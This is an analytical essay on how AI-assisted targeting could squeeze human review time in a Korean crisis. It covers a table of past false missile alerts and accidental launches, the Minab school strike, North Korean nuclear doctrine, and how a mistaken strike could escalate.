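For the war with Iran, the public knows only the claimed rate of about one target every three minutes in the first four days, not how long officers took to approve each one. Many officers would have been working at once, and analysts had probably studied many of the targets before the war, so each target could have had hours of attention or almost none. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may well be true, but it leaves open how long the person spends on each decision. The Pentagon could settle much of the argument,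 without revealing any target, by publishing the median review time and the share of nominations that officers rejected.

### Where the saved time goes

The case for AI is that searching, copying coordinates and matching weapons to targets take up minutes in which nobody is exercising judgement. If software does that work, the commander can spend those minutes deliberating. An officer who sees a launcher's image, its track and the nearby buildings on one screen can also judge better than one who has to telephone for each.

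Whether the time reaches the commander depends on how many more targets the software produces. Suppose a commander has T seconds to judge N nominations, so each gets T/N. Software then saves s seconds elsewhere and hands them over, but also multiplies the nominations by k. Each nomination now gets

(T + s)/(kN)

which is more than before only if k is smaller than 1 + s/T. With three minutes and three nominations, each gets 60 seconds. If the software saves two minutes, the commander comes out ahead only if there are fewer than five nominations. With ten, each gets 30 seconds, half as much as before the software arrived.

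The software is meant to improve detection, so k is likely to be large in a crisis. Army leaders also hope that firing units will choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour, which shows that they mean to use the time saved to handle more targets.

Commanders could also use the saved time to strike earlier, though the incentives don't all favor doing so. In the earlier model, when sensor passes are infrequent, another minute of checking lowers the chance of striking in time by only a few percentage points, and confirmation from a second sensor is well worth that. But against a crew that fires five minutes after leaving cover, an extra minute could remove the last chance to strike, and a commander who thinks the missile is nuclear will be reluctant to wait.

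Choi warns that faster decisions leave less time to communicate with an adversary and can start fighting sooner. North Korea might also feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early if it believed the software could find them all.

Commanders have to choose between these outcomes, because the software does not determine which one occurs. They could limit each officer to three nominations in three minutes, which would leave at least 60 seconds for each nomination. Ten launchers would then need four officers. The allies would have to train those officers beforehand and accept that a thirteenth launcher might wait. Without such a limit, the argument that AI protects judgement seems to me too hopeful for mobile launchers, though it may hold for fixed targets, which can wait an hour.

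### Protecting the decision

Rehearsal lets the two presidents settle the slowest questions before the three minutes begin. They could agree, for example, that a lone launcher in calm times is never a target, and that every identified launcher is a target after a salvo has hit South Korea. An officer would then only have to check which case applied. But a real crisis may fit neither. If North Korea fired a single missile at an empty island while fifty launchers dispersed, the presidents would have to decide within the three minutes.

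Rehearsals also have to include nominations that staff should reject. If every launcher in an exercise is real, staff learn that approving is always right. Planners could plant decoys and count how many the staff catch. If a team rejects all 30 planted decoys, planners can be 95 percent confident that it would miss no more than about one in ten under exercise conditions.

*Delegation with limits* saves the time it takes to reach a president. A field commander might have authority for two hours to strike launchers with raised missiles in one province, using no more than five weapons. Beyond those limits, the commander would have to ask again. The directive imposes similar limits of time and area on autonomous weapons, and they would make as much sense for people. But a lieutenant colonel could start a war that the president would have chosen to avoid, so delegation is much easier to defend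 after North Korea has attacked than before.

Two sources protect against a bad image if they are independent. The officer can be one of them, but only by looking at the image before seeing the software's label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Making people answer first, or wait for the AI's advice, reduced blind reliance more than showing them explanations did, but people liked those designs less. Food choices are very different from missile launchers, and an officer with 18 seconds could hardly form two opinions, but one with a minute could.

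A required reason to approve would make officers stop before clicking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people in a simulated cockpit task made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to answer for their performance or accuracy. The reason has to name evidence from outside the software, such as "missile raised in drone video at 6:04", because "high confidence score" only repeats the recommendation. If typing the reason takes eight seconds, an officer with 18 seconds to decide has ten left to look at the evidence. A menu would be faster, but staff would soon learn which item to press. Refusals should need no written reason, so that refusing is the quickest response under pressure.

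The remaining option is to make waiting less dangerous. Missile defence lets a president hold fire until radar shows an attack, which settles the question of intent. Suppose defenders get two attempts to intercept each missile, each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, and all attempts are independent. They would stop 96 percent of missiles, but the chance of stopping all of a dozen would be only 61 percent. The risk of a missile getting through might be tolerable if the warheads were conventional but would be appalling if they were nuclear, so missile defence gives a president the most time against small attacks.

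The directive already exempts supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases against sudden or massed attacks from the special senior review, even though they can choose targets themselves. A mistaken interception over South Korea can still kill people, but it is less likely to start a war than a mistaken strike on the North.

Dispersing aircraft and moving commanders to shelters would also reduce what the allies lose by waiting. These steps take hours, so leaders would have to order them before any launcher appeared, and North Korea might read them as preparation for an attack. They also wouldn't protect the people of Seoul, who can't disperse in five minutes. A president who waits in order to make a better decision therefore puts some of the risk on them.

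## What alerts and launches have already gone wrong?

South Korean forces have launched an air-defence missile by accident, fired a Hyunmoo that crashed near a city, and bombed one of their own towns. Seoul's city government has told residents to prepare to evacuate because of a satellite launch, and in July 2026 the army got ready to shoot down an American drone. Japan, Hawaii and India have made similar mistakes. None of these cases was a strike on North Korea, and a little over half began when someone skipped a check or misunderstood a message. The false alarms did little lasting damage because nobody was attacking and staff had time to correct them.

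| Date and place | What happened | What failed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2018, Hawaii | False missile alert to the whole state | Drill procedure | 38 minutes |
| 16 January 2018, Japan | False missile alert from the broadcaster NHK | Unclear | Within 5 minutes |
| 18 March 2019, Chuncheon | Accidental launch of a Cheongung missile | Communication among maintenance staff | Missile blew up in flight |
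| 9 March 2022, India | Cruise missile landed in Pakistan | Transport procedure | Public admission after 2 days |
| 4 October 2022, Gangneung | Hyunmoo-2C flew the wrong way and crashed | Gyroscope | Public explanation after hours |
| 3 November 2022, Japan | Late alert for a missile that never crossed the country | Radar tracking | Same morning |
| 13 April 2023, Hokkaido | Alert for a missile that was not going to land there | Radar tracking | About half an hour |
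| 31 May 2023, Seoul | Evacuation message during a satellite launch | Wording of an instruction | 22 minutes |
| 6 March 2025, Pocheon | Two jets bombed a town | Data entry and skipped checks | None before impact |
| April and May 2025, border | Soldiers fired machine guns northwards by accident | Weapon handling | Broadcast to the North |
| April 2026, South Korea | Military did not promptly identify a failed North Korean launch | Radar coverage | Later, from US intelligence |
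| 30 July 2026, Paju and Cheorwon | Army took a US drone for an enemy aircraft | Flight notice and approval | About an hour |
| 16 October 2026, Japan | False warning of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake | Software | 8 minutes |

### Missiles, bombs and stray bullets

On 18 March 2019, a Cheongung, a South Korean air-defence missile, launched accidentally during a routine maintenance check near an air base in Chuncheon, north-east of Seoul. It exploded in mid-air and hurt nobody. The missile was designed to do that if its guidance system did not work properly after lift-off, according to the South Korean news agency Yonhap. Three days later, investigators blamed miscommunication among the maintenance staff (Lim, 2019, *Miscommunication found to have caused accidental missile launch*).

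On the night of 4 October 2022, the allies were firing missiles into the sea in response to a North Korean missile that had flown over Japan. One South Korean missile, a Hyunmoo-2C, flew west instead of east and landed on a military golf course, 700 metres from a house. The propellant burned, but a safety device kept the warhead from exploding, The Korea Times reported. South Korea could use the same type of missile for Kill Chain.

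Many people in Gangneung heard the blasts, saw the fire and thought North Korea had attacked. The military gave them no explanation for hours, according to The War Zone's *Ballistic Missile Failure Caused Explosion At South Korean Airbase*. The Pentagon knew about the missile failure almost at once because US soldiers were nearby. The chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs apologised two days later. In December the military traced the failure to an error in the gyroscope, which measures the direction the missile is pointing, according to Jang's *The Cause of the 'Hyeonmu Naktan Accident' Is a Gyroscope Error*.

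India's accident is the only one in the table in which a missile landed in a rival nuclear power. On 9 March 2022 a BrahMos cruise missile came down about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Pakistan did not fire back. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction, but in August it dismissed three officers for not following procedure. The air force later told a Delhi court that a convoy commander had let the launcher move without making sure that the missiles' combat connectors were unplugged, Samaa TV reported. India's first explanation was wrong, or at least very incomplete.

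On 5 March 2025, the day before KF-16 pilots mistakenly bombed Pocheon, one of them read out the target coordinates while another typed them into the mission planning system, entering 00 in the latitude instead of 05, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Air Force*. If those digits are minutes of latitude, as the format suggests, the error moved the target about nine kilometres south. The pilots then changed a value that the software had generated automatically, defence ministry investigators told The Asia Business Daily. The lead pilot should have checked the target at least three times but did not, the air force said in The Korea Herald's *Pilot failed to check coordinates 3 times in fighter jet bombing accident*.

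The next day, the two jets dropped eight bombs outside the training range. They injured 52 people, 38 of them civilians, according to the city's estimate in The Korea Times' *Two Air Force unit commanders additionally booked over accidental jet bombing* (2025).

South Korean soldiers have also fired across the border by accident. On 23 April 2025, a soldier at a post inside the Demilitarized Zone fired one heavy machine-gun round towards the North. The military broadcast a message to the North saying it was a mistake, and officials disclosed the incident to the South Korean public four days later, according to The Korea Times (2025). About a month later, soldiers on the western front accidentally fired another machine gun towards the North, and the military saw no unusual activity there in response, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Machine Gun Discharge Toward North at Western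 Front GOP*.

No North Korean military response to any of these accidents is publicly known, but Pyongyang does count the shots that South Korean troops fire on purpose. In October 2026, Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo-jong, claimed that they had fired 201 warning shots and made 2,780 warning broadcasts, and she threatened to deploy more tactical weapons (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'*). Seoul called the shots and broadcasts legitimate defensive measures under the armistice. A North Korean guard who hears a stray round may be unable to tell it from a warning shot, and may not believe a loudspeaker announcement that it was an accident.

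### Alerts that frightened the wrong people

A siren sounded in Seoul for about a minute at 6:32 a.m. on 31 May 2023, just after North Korea launched its satellite rocket. At 6:41 the city government sent a text advising residents to prepare to evacuate, children and the elderly first, but did not explain why or where to go. The interior ministry announced at 7:03 that the city had sent the message by mistake, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety*. The city sent its own cancellation at 7:25.

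Seoul's mistaken alert came from an ambiguous instruction. The interior ministry had warned two island townships near the border, Baengnyeong and Daecheong, and told "areas not receiving the alert" to issue one themselves. The city thought this included Seoul. The ministry said it had meant only places within the two townships that the alert had not reached, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul City-Ministry of the Interior 'Passing the Buck'* (2023).

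Mayor Oh Se-hoon apologised for the confusion but denied that it was a false alarm, arguing that officials should overreact when safety is at stake. That is a reasonable rule for telling people to shelter, since a needless warning does much less harm than a missing one. But the text came nine minutes after the siren, and a missile fired from 300 kilometres away lands in about five minutes, so in a real attack the text would have arrived too late.

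Japan's warning system, J-Alert, has had trouble with missiles that disappear from radar. In November 2022 it told people in three prefectures to take shelter, then announced that a missile had already crossed Japan two minutes before the warning. The government later said the missile had not crossed Japan.

On 13 April 2023 the Japanese defence ministry announced a launch at 7:26 a.m. Just before 8, people in Hokkaido received a J-Alert warning to take cover. Flights and high-speed trains stopped for about half an hour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Issues and Corrects North Korea Missile Evacuation Alert*. The alert may not have been as late as it seems, because the crew fired the missile on a steep path, which keeps it in the air longer.

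The missile had vanished from Japan's radar immediately after detection, and further analysis showed that it could not land on Japanese territory, the government's spokesman said, according to The African Mirror. The fire agency, which sends the alerts, updated this one when the defence ministry told it that the missile was not heading for Hokkaido. An agency official said the agency was "not privy to the details" of the ministry's analysis, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan defends cancelled missile alert sent to millions of residents* (2023). The government insisted that the alert was not an error. Warning people about a missile that might be coming was probably right, but such an uncertain track would be very weak grounds for ordering a strike.

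On 13 January 2018, a Hawaii state warning officer mistook a shift-change drill for a real missile threat and sent an alert to every phone in the state. US Pacific Command, which tells the state about real missile threats, quickly established that there was no missile, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The governor knew this two minutes after the alert, but the officer's agency took 13 minutes to tell the public on social media and 38 to send a correction to phones. The governor was slow to share the denial because he did not know his Twitter password, MPR News (2018) reported.

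Three days later the Japanese broadcaster NHK told users of its app that North Korea had probably launched a missile. It corrected the message within five minutes, according to CSIS's *False "Inbound Missile" Alerts in Hawaii and Japan*.

The clearest software error in the table came from Japan's earthquake warning system. On 16 October 2026 it misjudged where a magnitude 6.9 earthquake to the north, in Russia's Kamchatka, had started, and estimated its magnitude at 9.9. The system works automatically and, like missile-warning software, has to estimate the whole event from its first seconds, when the tremors are still faint. It warned a wide area of northern and central Japan to expect violent shaking, and the weather agency cancelled the warning eight minutes later, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The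 strongest shaking recorded in Japan was 1 on a scale that goes up to 7.

### The American drone

The case most like an allied strike happened on 30 July 2026, when US Marines training with South Korean Marines in Paju, north of Seoul, flew a reconnaissance drone. The South Korean Army's 1st Corps detected it near the border, could not tell whose it was, and declared Durumi, the alert for enemy drones. Troops prepared to shoot it down. They took about an hour to establish that it was American, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea evacuates border residents after US drone mix-up*.

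The 1st Corps already had the information it needed, because the Americans had texted the flight plan to a working-level officer there the day before. The text mentioned only an altitude that the allies had approved earlier, and the drone's higher planned altitude was in a document attached as a photograph. *Military seeks closer coordination with US forces after drone misidentification* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the officer assumed the flight was routine and did not report it. A flight at that height also needed written approval from the South Korean Air Force, which the Americans had not obtained, as both sides had got used to sending texts instead.

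At about 2:30 p.m., after a U.S. military drone was mistaken for an unidentified aircraft, village heads in Cheorwon received a message telling people north of the civilian control line to shelter or leave. No evacuation took place, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. military drone mistaken for unidentified aircraft, border evacuation alert triggered*. The public did not learn whose drone it was until near sunset, The Herald Business' *Cheorwon drone alert rattles residents* reported.

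Software that clears airspace for a missile would not have had this drone's flight plan either, because the plan was in a photograph sent to one officer. In a war, with many more drones in the air, an hour would be far too long to identify one.

### Was it mostly procedure?

Human errors in procedure, communication or handling caused seven of the thirteen incidents in the table: Hawaii, the Cheongung, India, Seoul, Pocheon, the border machine guns and the American drone. Problems with equipment, sensors or software caused five, and the cause of NHK's alert is unclear.

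The split is also less clear than the count suggests. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) blamed Hawaii's alert on both human error and inadequate safeguards. Better software could have made the mistake harder to make. At Pocheon, a planning system that compared each target with the boundaries of the training range would have caught the nine-kilometre error. The table includes only accidents that became public.

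Careless staff do not explain every failure, and more drills would not have fixed the problems in two cases. The Hyunmoo-2C's gyroscope failed even though all earlier launches of that missile type that year had succeeded, and the military ruled out poor training. In April 2026 South Korea did not promptly identify a North Korean launch that seems to have failed in flight, and confirmed it later with US intelligence. The Korea Herald's *South Korea's military faces scrutiny over handling of North Korean missile launches* reports that a Joint Chiefs official said the Earth's curvature leaves blind spots and that a missile that breaks up early is hard to track.

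Calm conditions did leave time to correct the false alarms. People in Hawaii were afraid for 38 minutes and people in Seoul for at least 22, but no one was about to fire a weapon because of either message. Calm helped much less in the weapons accidents. Nobody could call back the BrahMos, the Hyunmoo or the bombs over Pocheon. The Pocheon pilots had most of a day to find the wrong digit but did not use that time. Conditions were not entirely calm at Gangneung either, since North Korea had just fired a missile over Japan.

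Apart from NHK's, every public correction in the table took longer than the three minutes that Hong's timetable allows for a decision. This comparison is a little unfair, because Pacific Command and Hawaii's governor knew the alert was false long before the public did, and a commander would be closer to the sensors than the public is. The drone incident is a better guide to what a commander might face. The army itself needed an hour to find the answer, even though the headquarters that raised the alarm already had it.

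Yoo In-seok, a retired colonel who led the Joint Chiefs' planning for responses to weapons of mass destruction, told The Korea Herald that Kill Chain is only for cases with "a high degree of certainty that a launch is imminent". That threshold should keep a commander from acting on something like Seoul's text message. It offers less protection against a mistake like Pocheon's, where the pilots did not realize anything was wrong.

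### What changed afterwards

After the Seoul message, the South Korean government planned to overhaul its alerts to include who, when, where, what, how and why, according to Free Malaysia Today's *S. Korea to overhaul emergency alert system after fiasco* (2023). The FCC recommended that emergency workers stop using the phrase "This is not a drill" in drills, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). Hawaii's agency also asked its vendor for more technical safeguards in the alert software. These are sensible changes, but there seems to be no public test of whether people now understand alerts better or reach shelter sooner.

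Clearer wording also does not protect against forged alerts. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Warnsystem J-Alert lässt sich mit falschen Daten täuschen* that J-Alert's receivers cannot reliably distinguish false satellite messages from real ones, and that a security researcher was able to feed the system false data.

South Korea planned to inspect every Hyunmoo-2C missile by March 2023 and adjust its launch sites to protect the public. It also planned a device that would separate the warhead from the propellant if a missile flew off course. The military would not say exactly how many it had fired in 2022, so outsiders can't work out a failure rate before or after the repairs. Ten launches in a row without a failure would not rule out a high failure rate, because a missile that fails one time in four would still have such a run about 6 percent of the time.

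After the Pocheon bombing, the air force suspended both pilots from flying for a year and promised to strengthen its duplicate checks. Investigators opened criminal cases against the pilots and two of their commanders. Whether extra checks help depends on who does them. If three checks each independently caught 95 percent of typing errors, only one error in 8,000 would get past all of them. But if one tired pilot does all three, he can skip them all for the same reason, as happened here. A check by someone who has not seen the first entry helps more than a fourth check by the same pilot.

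*Airspace.* After the drone incident, the allies' militaries promised closer coordination, and the defence ministry removed the commander of the 1st Corps. On 3 August, the day before the ministry's emergency meeting on the subject became public, troops from the same corps came within moments of shooting down a South Korean drone on an approved test flight, according to Seong Il-jong, an opposition lawmaker cited in The Herald Business' *Cracks in military's reporting, readiness and weapons management*. The Joint Chiefs said that the drone had climbed above its approved 500 feet and that troops had followed normal procedure to identify it. The incident came too soon to count against the reforms, and if the Joint Chiefs are right, the identification procedure worked.

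*Border guns.* The 1st Corps had already tried to prevent accidental shots by telling soldiers in the first half of 2026 to keep their heavy machine guns unloaded on guard duty, with the ammunition beside them. The Joint Chiefs said they had not known about the change, and announced that the army's Ground Operations Command would inspect all six of its corps, according to The Korea Times' *Military to inspect all Army corps* (2026). The standing rule is to keep the guns loaded so that soldiers can respond at once. Unloading them reduces the risk of an accidental shot but slows the response to an attack, and the corps appears to have made that choice without telling the headquarters that would have to rely on it.

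## What follows if the wrong target is struck?

A mistaken strike could start a war if Pyongyang took it for the first blow of a larger attack. The risk depends on what the weapon hits, how tense relations already are, and what North Korea's leaders expect next. The allies would struggle to explain the mistake to Pyongyang, because no official communication line between the two Koreas worked in 2026.

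### Types of mistake

The allies could misidentify the object they strike. It might be a decoy, which would cost North Korea little to lose, or a civilian vehicle or site, such as a logging truck or a warehouse where villagers are sheltering.

The allies could also hit a real launcher for the wrong reason. Its crew might be on exercise, or it might be loaded and deployed with no attack planned, perhaps because its commanders feared an allied strike and moved it out of a tunnel the allies knew about. Staff could also mistake a conventional unit for a nuclear one and strike it sooner or harder than they otherwise would.

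### Fifty nominations

Suppose software nominates 50 targets and is right about each one 95 percent of the time. On average, it will make 2.5 mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. That chance passes 50 percent at the fourteenth target. To keep it to 10 percent over 50 targets, the software would need to be right about each one 99.8 percent of the time.

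If officers caught half of the software's mistakes, the expected number of mistaken strikes would fall to 1.25, but the chance of at least one would still be 72 percent.

Errors in a real campaign would probably not be independent, because the same weather, decoys and databases affect many targets at once. Suppose the software is 98 percent accurate on nine days out of ten but only 68 percent accurate on the tenth, when it snows. Its average accuracy is still 95 percent and the average number of mistakes is still 2.5, although it makes an average of one mistake on an ordinary day and 16 on a snowy day. The chance of at least one mistake falls to 67 percent, but the chance of many mistakes on the same day rises.

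Errors about intent would cluster even more. If 50 launchers are out because of a national exercise, an officer who mistakes the exercise for an attack is wrong about all 50, however well the software recognises launchers.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented recent strike on a misidentified site hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon's investigators have not published their report, so most of the details come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose account ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

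The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it was walled off by 2017 and had a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a military facility, and staff loaded the school into Maven along with other potential targets.

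With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken hours. Some of them expected it to flag stale or inconsistent data, and the officials did not know why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different programs. If both are right, some staff trusted the warnings while others bypassed them.

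Human checks also failed. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, intelligence officers are supposed to compare old target data with newer satellite imagery. But the targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that a reviewer with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The Pentagon had also cut US Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

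In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission reached the same conclusion about a second strike that day, in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

A school does not move, so American staff had years to find this mistake. They were rushed by their own timetable, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff hunting a launcher would have a recent picture of the vehicle but would still depend on older records, including maps of civilian buildings, the no-strike list and the list of tunnels to watch. One outdated database could introduce errors into many target nominations at once.

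Palantir has since built a tool into Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. It is hard to know how much protection the tool gives without a count of the anomalies it missed. The tool checks records, so it would not have helped much in a case like the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, where US forces misread what they were watching and killed ten civilians.

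### What North Korea has said it would do

North Korea replaced its nuclear law on 8 September 2022. The 2013 law allowed nuclear weapons only to repel an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state, or to retaliate. The new law allows preemptive use if North Korea detects an imminent attack with weapons of mass destruction, or an imminent attack of any kind on its leadership or nuclear command, according to the Reuters report *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. Other grounds include a threat to the country's existence or people, and the need to gain the upper hand in a war, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use*.

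North Korea's nuclear law contains a clause that is especially worrying after a mistaken strike. AKIpress' *North Korea declares being a nuclear state* (2022) reports that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command system, a nuclear strike on the source of the provocation can follow "automatically and immediately". The law also gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons". The two provisions are in tension, since an automatic strike is most useful when Kim can no longer give orders.

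None of the law's reported conditions for nuclear use mentions the loss of a single launcher. But CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* interprets the law as a signal that North Korea would strike first with tactical nuclear weapons to deter operations against its leadership or "critical military infrastructure". A nuclear-capable launcher might count as critical military infrastructure, and Kim would decide whether it did.

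The law is a weak guide to what Kim would do. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* observed that a largely symbolic legislature passed it and that it is unlikely to restrain Pyongyang if the leadership wants a different policy. Kim could also do much less than the law allows. He might shell a border island, fire conventional missiles at the base that launched the strike, or do nothing.

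Kim's own statements are blunter. In July 2022, weeks before the law passed, he said that South Korea's government and army "will be annihilated" if they attempted preemption. In October 2026, his sister Kim Yo-jong threatened to put more weapons near the border and called the situation there "very unstable", according to The Korea Times' *Unification ministry urges N. Korea to halt armistice violations* (2026). Neither threat, as reported, accounts for a mistaken strike by the South.

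### What Pyongyang would see

If the missile hit a *decoy*, North Korean officers would know at once that they had lost nothing. Kim could ignore the strike, publicise it or call it an act of war. Because nobody had died, he could hold back more easily than in the other cases. But he would also have learned that the allies were willing to fire first, and he might send out his real launchers before the allies found them.

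If the strike hits civilians, local officials could report a burning truck and bodies before anyone in Seoul had looked at the damage. Pyongyang might guess that the allies had hit the wrong vehicle, but it might also wonder what nearby target they had meant to hit. Panda (2022) described a wartime version of this danger in *South Korea's "Decapitation" Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits*. In that scenario, South Korea bombs an underground site without knowing that Kim is close by, and he concludes that it tried to kill him. South Korea's public threats against his life make that conclusion easier to reach.

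If the strike hits a launcher *on exercise*, Pyongyang would know that it had ordered no attack, so any South Korean claim to have seen clear signs of one would sound like a pretext. The military loss would be small, perhaps four missiles out of the thousand or so that 250 four-tube launchers can carry, but Pyongyang would fear another strike. Commanders would probably order other crews out of their shelters to save them, and allied sensors would then show dozens of launchers dispersing minutes after the first explosion. To allied staff who thought they had just stopped an attack, the dispersal would look like the rest of it.

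Striking a *loaded launcher with no attack planned* is the more dangerous mistake, because a crisis has probably already begun and the missile may be nuclear. Panda noted signs in 2022 that Kim might let field commanders release tactical nuclear weapons, possibly only during a crisis. If Kim had done so, a commander who had just lost one launcher and could not reach Pyongyang might decide alone whether to fire the others.

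If allied staff mistake a conventional unit for a nuclear one, they may use several missiles where one would do, and hit the unit's headquarters too. North Korean officers would know that the battery carried only conventional warheads, so a strike on that scale could look to them like the start of a general offensive. Mistaking a nuclear unit for a conventional one is at least as bad, because Kim would believe the allies had begun attacking his nuclear force when they thought they had only destroyed some artillery.

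### South Korea's missiles in fixed shelters

After any of these mistakes, Kim would have to guess what was coming next, and South Korea's missiles would make that harder. The three KTSSM sites that Eveleth found with his colleague Jeffrey Lewis lie 60 to 90 kilometres from the Demilitarized Zone. They estimate that the nine bunkers there have 38 launch bays with room for eight missiles each, or 304 in all, though the number deployed could be lower if some bays are empty.

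On the blog Arms Control Wonk, Eveleth calculated how easily a nuclear missile could destroy these sites. The chance that one warhead destroys its target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((L/CEP)²)

where L is the distance at which the blast still destroys the building, and CEP is the radius of the circle in which half of the missiles land. He assumed a KN-23 with a 10-kiloton warhead and a CEP of 80 metres. The bunkers stand above ground and can probably withstand less than 30 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, which makes L about 420 metres and P more than 99.99 percent. Even if they could withstand 200 pounds, L would be 180 metres and P 97 percent. Because the buildings at each site stand close together, one warhead could destroy all of them. Three warheads, one for each site, would then have about a 91 percent chance of destroying all 304 missiles, provided that the missiles arrive and the warheads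 work.

Eveleth concludes that South Korea either does not expect a nuclear attack on the sites or, more likely, plans to fire the missiles before such an attack. North Korea also plans to use nuclear weapons early, against US forces in South Korea and Japan, and Kim has to be alive to give the order. In a crisis, each side would therefore be under pressure to act before the other.

Shin Seung-Ki of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean research institute, rejected this reading. He said that if deterrence failed, South Korea would use the missiles to quickly neutralise North Korea's nuclear-capable missiles, and that "we do not approach this from a preemptive strike standpoint". Eveleth called the reply nonsensical, arguing that keeping hundreds of missiles ready to destroy an enemy's forces before they can act amounts to a preemptive doctrine.

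Shin could be right about intentions. A crew in a fixed shelter might be able to fire after radar detects an incoming missile. If that missile came from 300 kilometres away, the crew would have about five minutes. Firing then would be a response to an attack, but it would also mean launching hundreds of missiles with little time to find out whether the warning was false. The shelters therefore create pressure to fire early, whatever their planners intended.

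North Korea cannot check those intentions either. One version of the KTSSM can reach Pyongyang from these sites, and in its official photograph South Korea blurred the details that would have shown which version was inside. Kim would have to decide whether a strike on one launcher was a mistake or the start of an attack with several hundred missiles, some of them aimed at him.

### Does the threat prevent a war or start one?

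According to Choi, military AI could cause escalation in two ways besides leaving less time to talk. First, imperfect software can lead the allies to act on a wrong prediction. Second, if North Korea jammed or hit a single network hub, intending only a limited attack, Seoul or Washington might mistake this for an attempt to cripple their whole command and respond much harder. Software that works well could also be dangerous, because Kim might use his missiles early for fear of losing them.

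Choi's argument rests on reasoning about incentives, since no country has fought a nuclear-armed opponent with these systems. Her paper also presents the counterarguments that better detection strengthens deterrence and that accurate monitoring of the border could prevent false alerts.

The case for a credible preemptive threat starts with Kim, who makes the decisions in North Korea. He might accept heavy damage to his economy or his army in a limited war, so the allies have to threaten what he would need to win and survive. If he expects to lose his launchers before they fire, he has little to gain from a nuclear strike. If he decides to attack anyway, each launcher that the allies destroy in time could save a great many people in Seoul. Panda sets out much of this logic for strikes on the leadership but rejects it, arguing that North Korea's larger and more varied arsenal has made the threat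 too likely to provoke what it is meant to prevent.

The threat to strike North Korea's launchers can deter Kim only if he believes they are safe as long as he does not attack. Otherwise he gains nothing by holding back. A mistaken strike would destroy that belief, so the allies' error rate affects deterrence as well as how many of the wrong people they kill.

A rough calculation shows how sure a president would need to be. Let p be the chance that an attack is really coming, s the chance that the strike stops it, and H the harm if it goes ahead. Let q be the chance that a mistaken strike starts a war, and W the harm of that war. Striking does more good than harm only if

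p × s × H > (1 − p) × q × W

Suppose s is one third, q is 30 percent, and the two harms are equal. The president would need to be at least 47 percent sure before striking. If the war would be ten times worse than the attack, for example because the attack was a single missile aimed at an airfield, the threshold rises to 90 percent. An alarm like the one in the earlier crisis example, which was right 68 percent of the time, would justify a strike in the first case but not the second. The formula understates the threshold because it ignores the chance that hitting a real attacker also makes the war bigger.

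Panda would keep the sensors and weapons but use them to hit launchers after they have fired, alongside missile defence, hardened bases and civil defence. That would remove most of the danger of starting a war by mistake. But the allies would no longer try to destroy the first missile before launch, and it might be nuclear.

War games could test some of these guesses, but no published game seems to have made players respond to a mistaken strike on a North Korean launcher. The games that The Diplomat mentioned concerned the allies' command structure. A useful game would give the North Korean team only what its radars and local officers could report, then tell it in half of the runs that a hotline works and in the other half that it does not. Because the players would not be Kim, the results would be better evidence about confusion between the two sides than about whether he would use nuclear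 weapons.

### Limiting the harm

The hotlines between the two Koreas were down in 2026. In June, President Lee said that the emergency lines and every other channel to the North had been severed (Xinhua, *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off*, 2026). South Korea's defence ministry confirmed in October that all the official military lines were down and that the two sides were relying on public statements (Xinhua, *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue*, 2026). In early November, after the mine blast in the Demilitarized Zone, the UN secretary-general called for the channels to reopen, and his spokesman said that contact between the two militaries could help prevent accidents and miscalculations (The Korea Times, *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions*, 2026).

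United Nations Command has had its own line to the North Korean army at Panmunjom, but its condition in 2026 is not clear from public reports.

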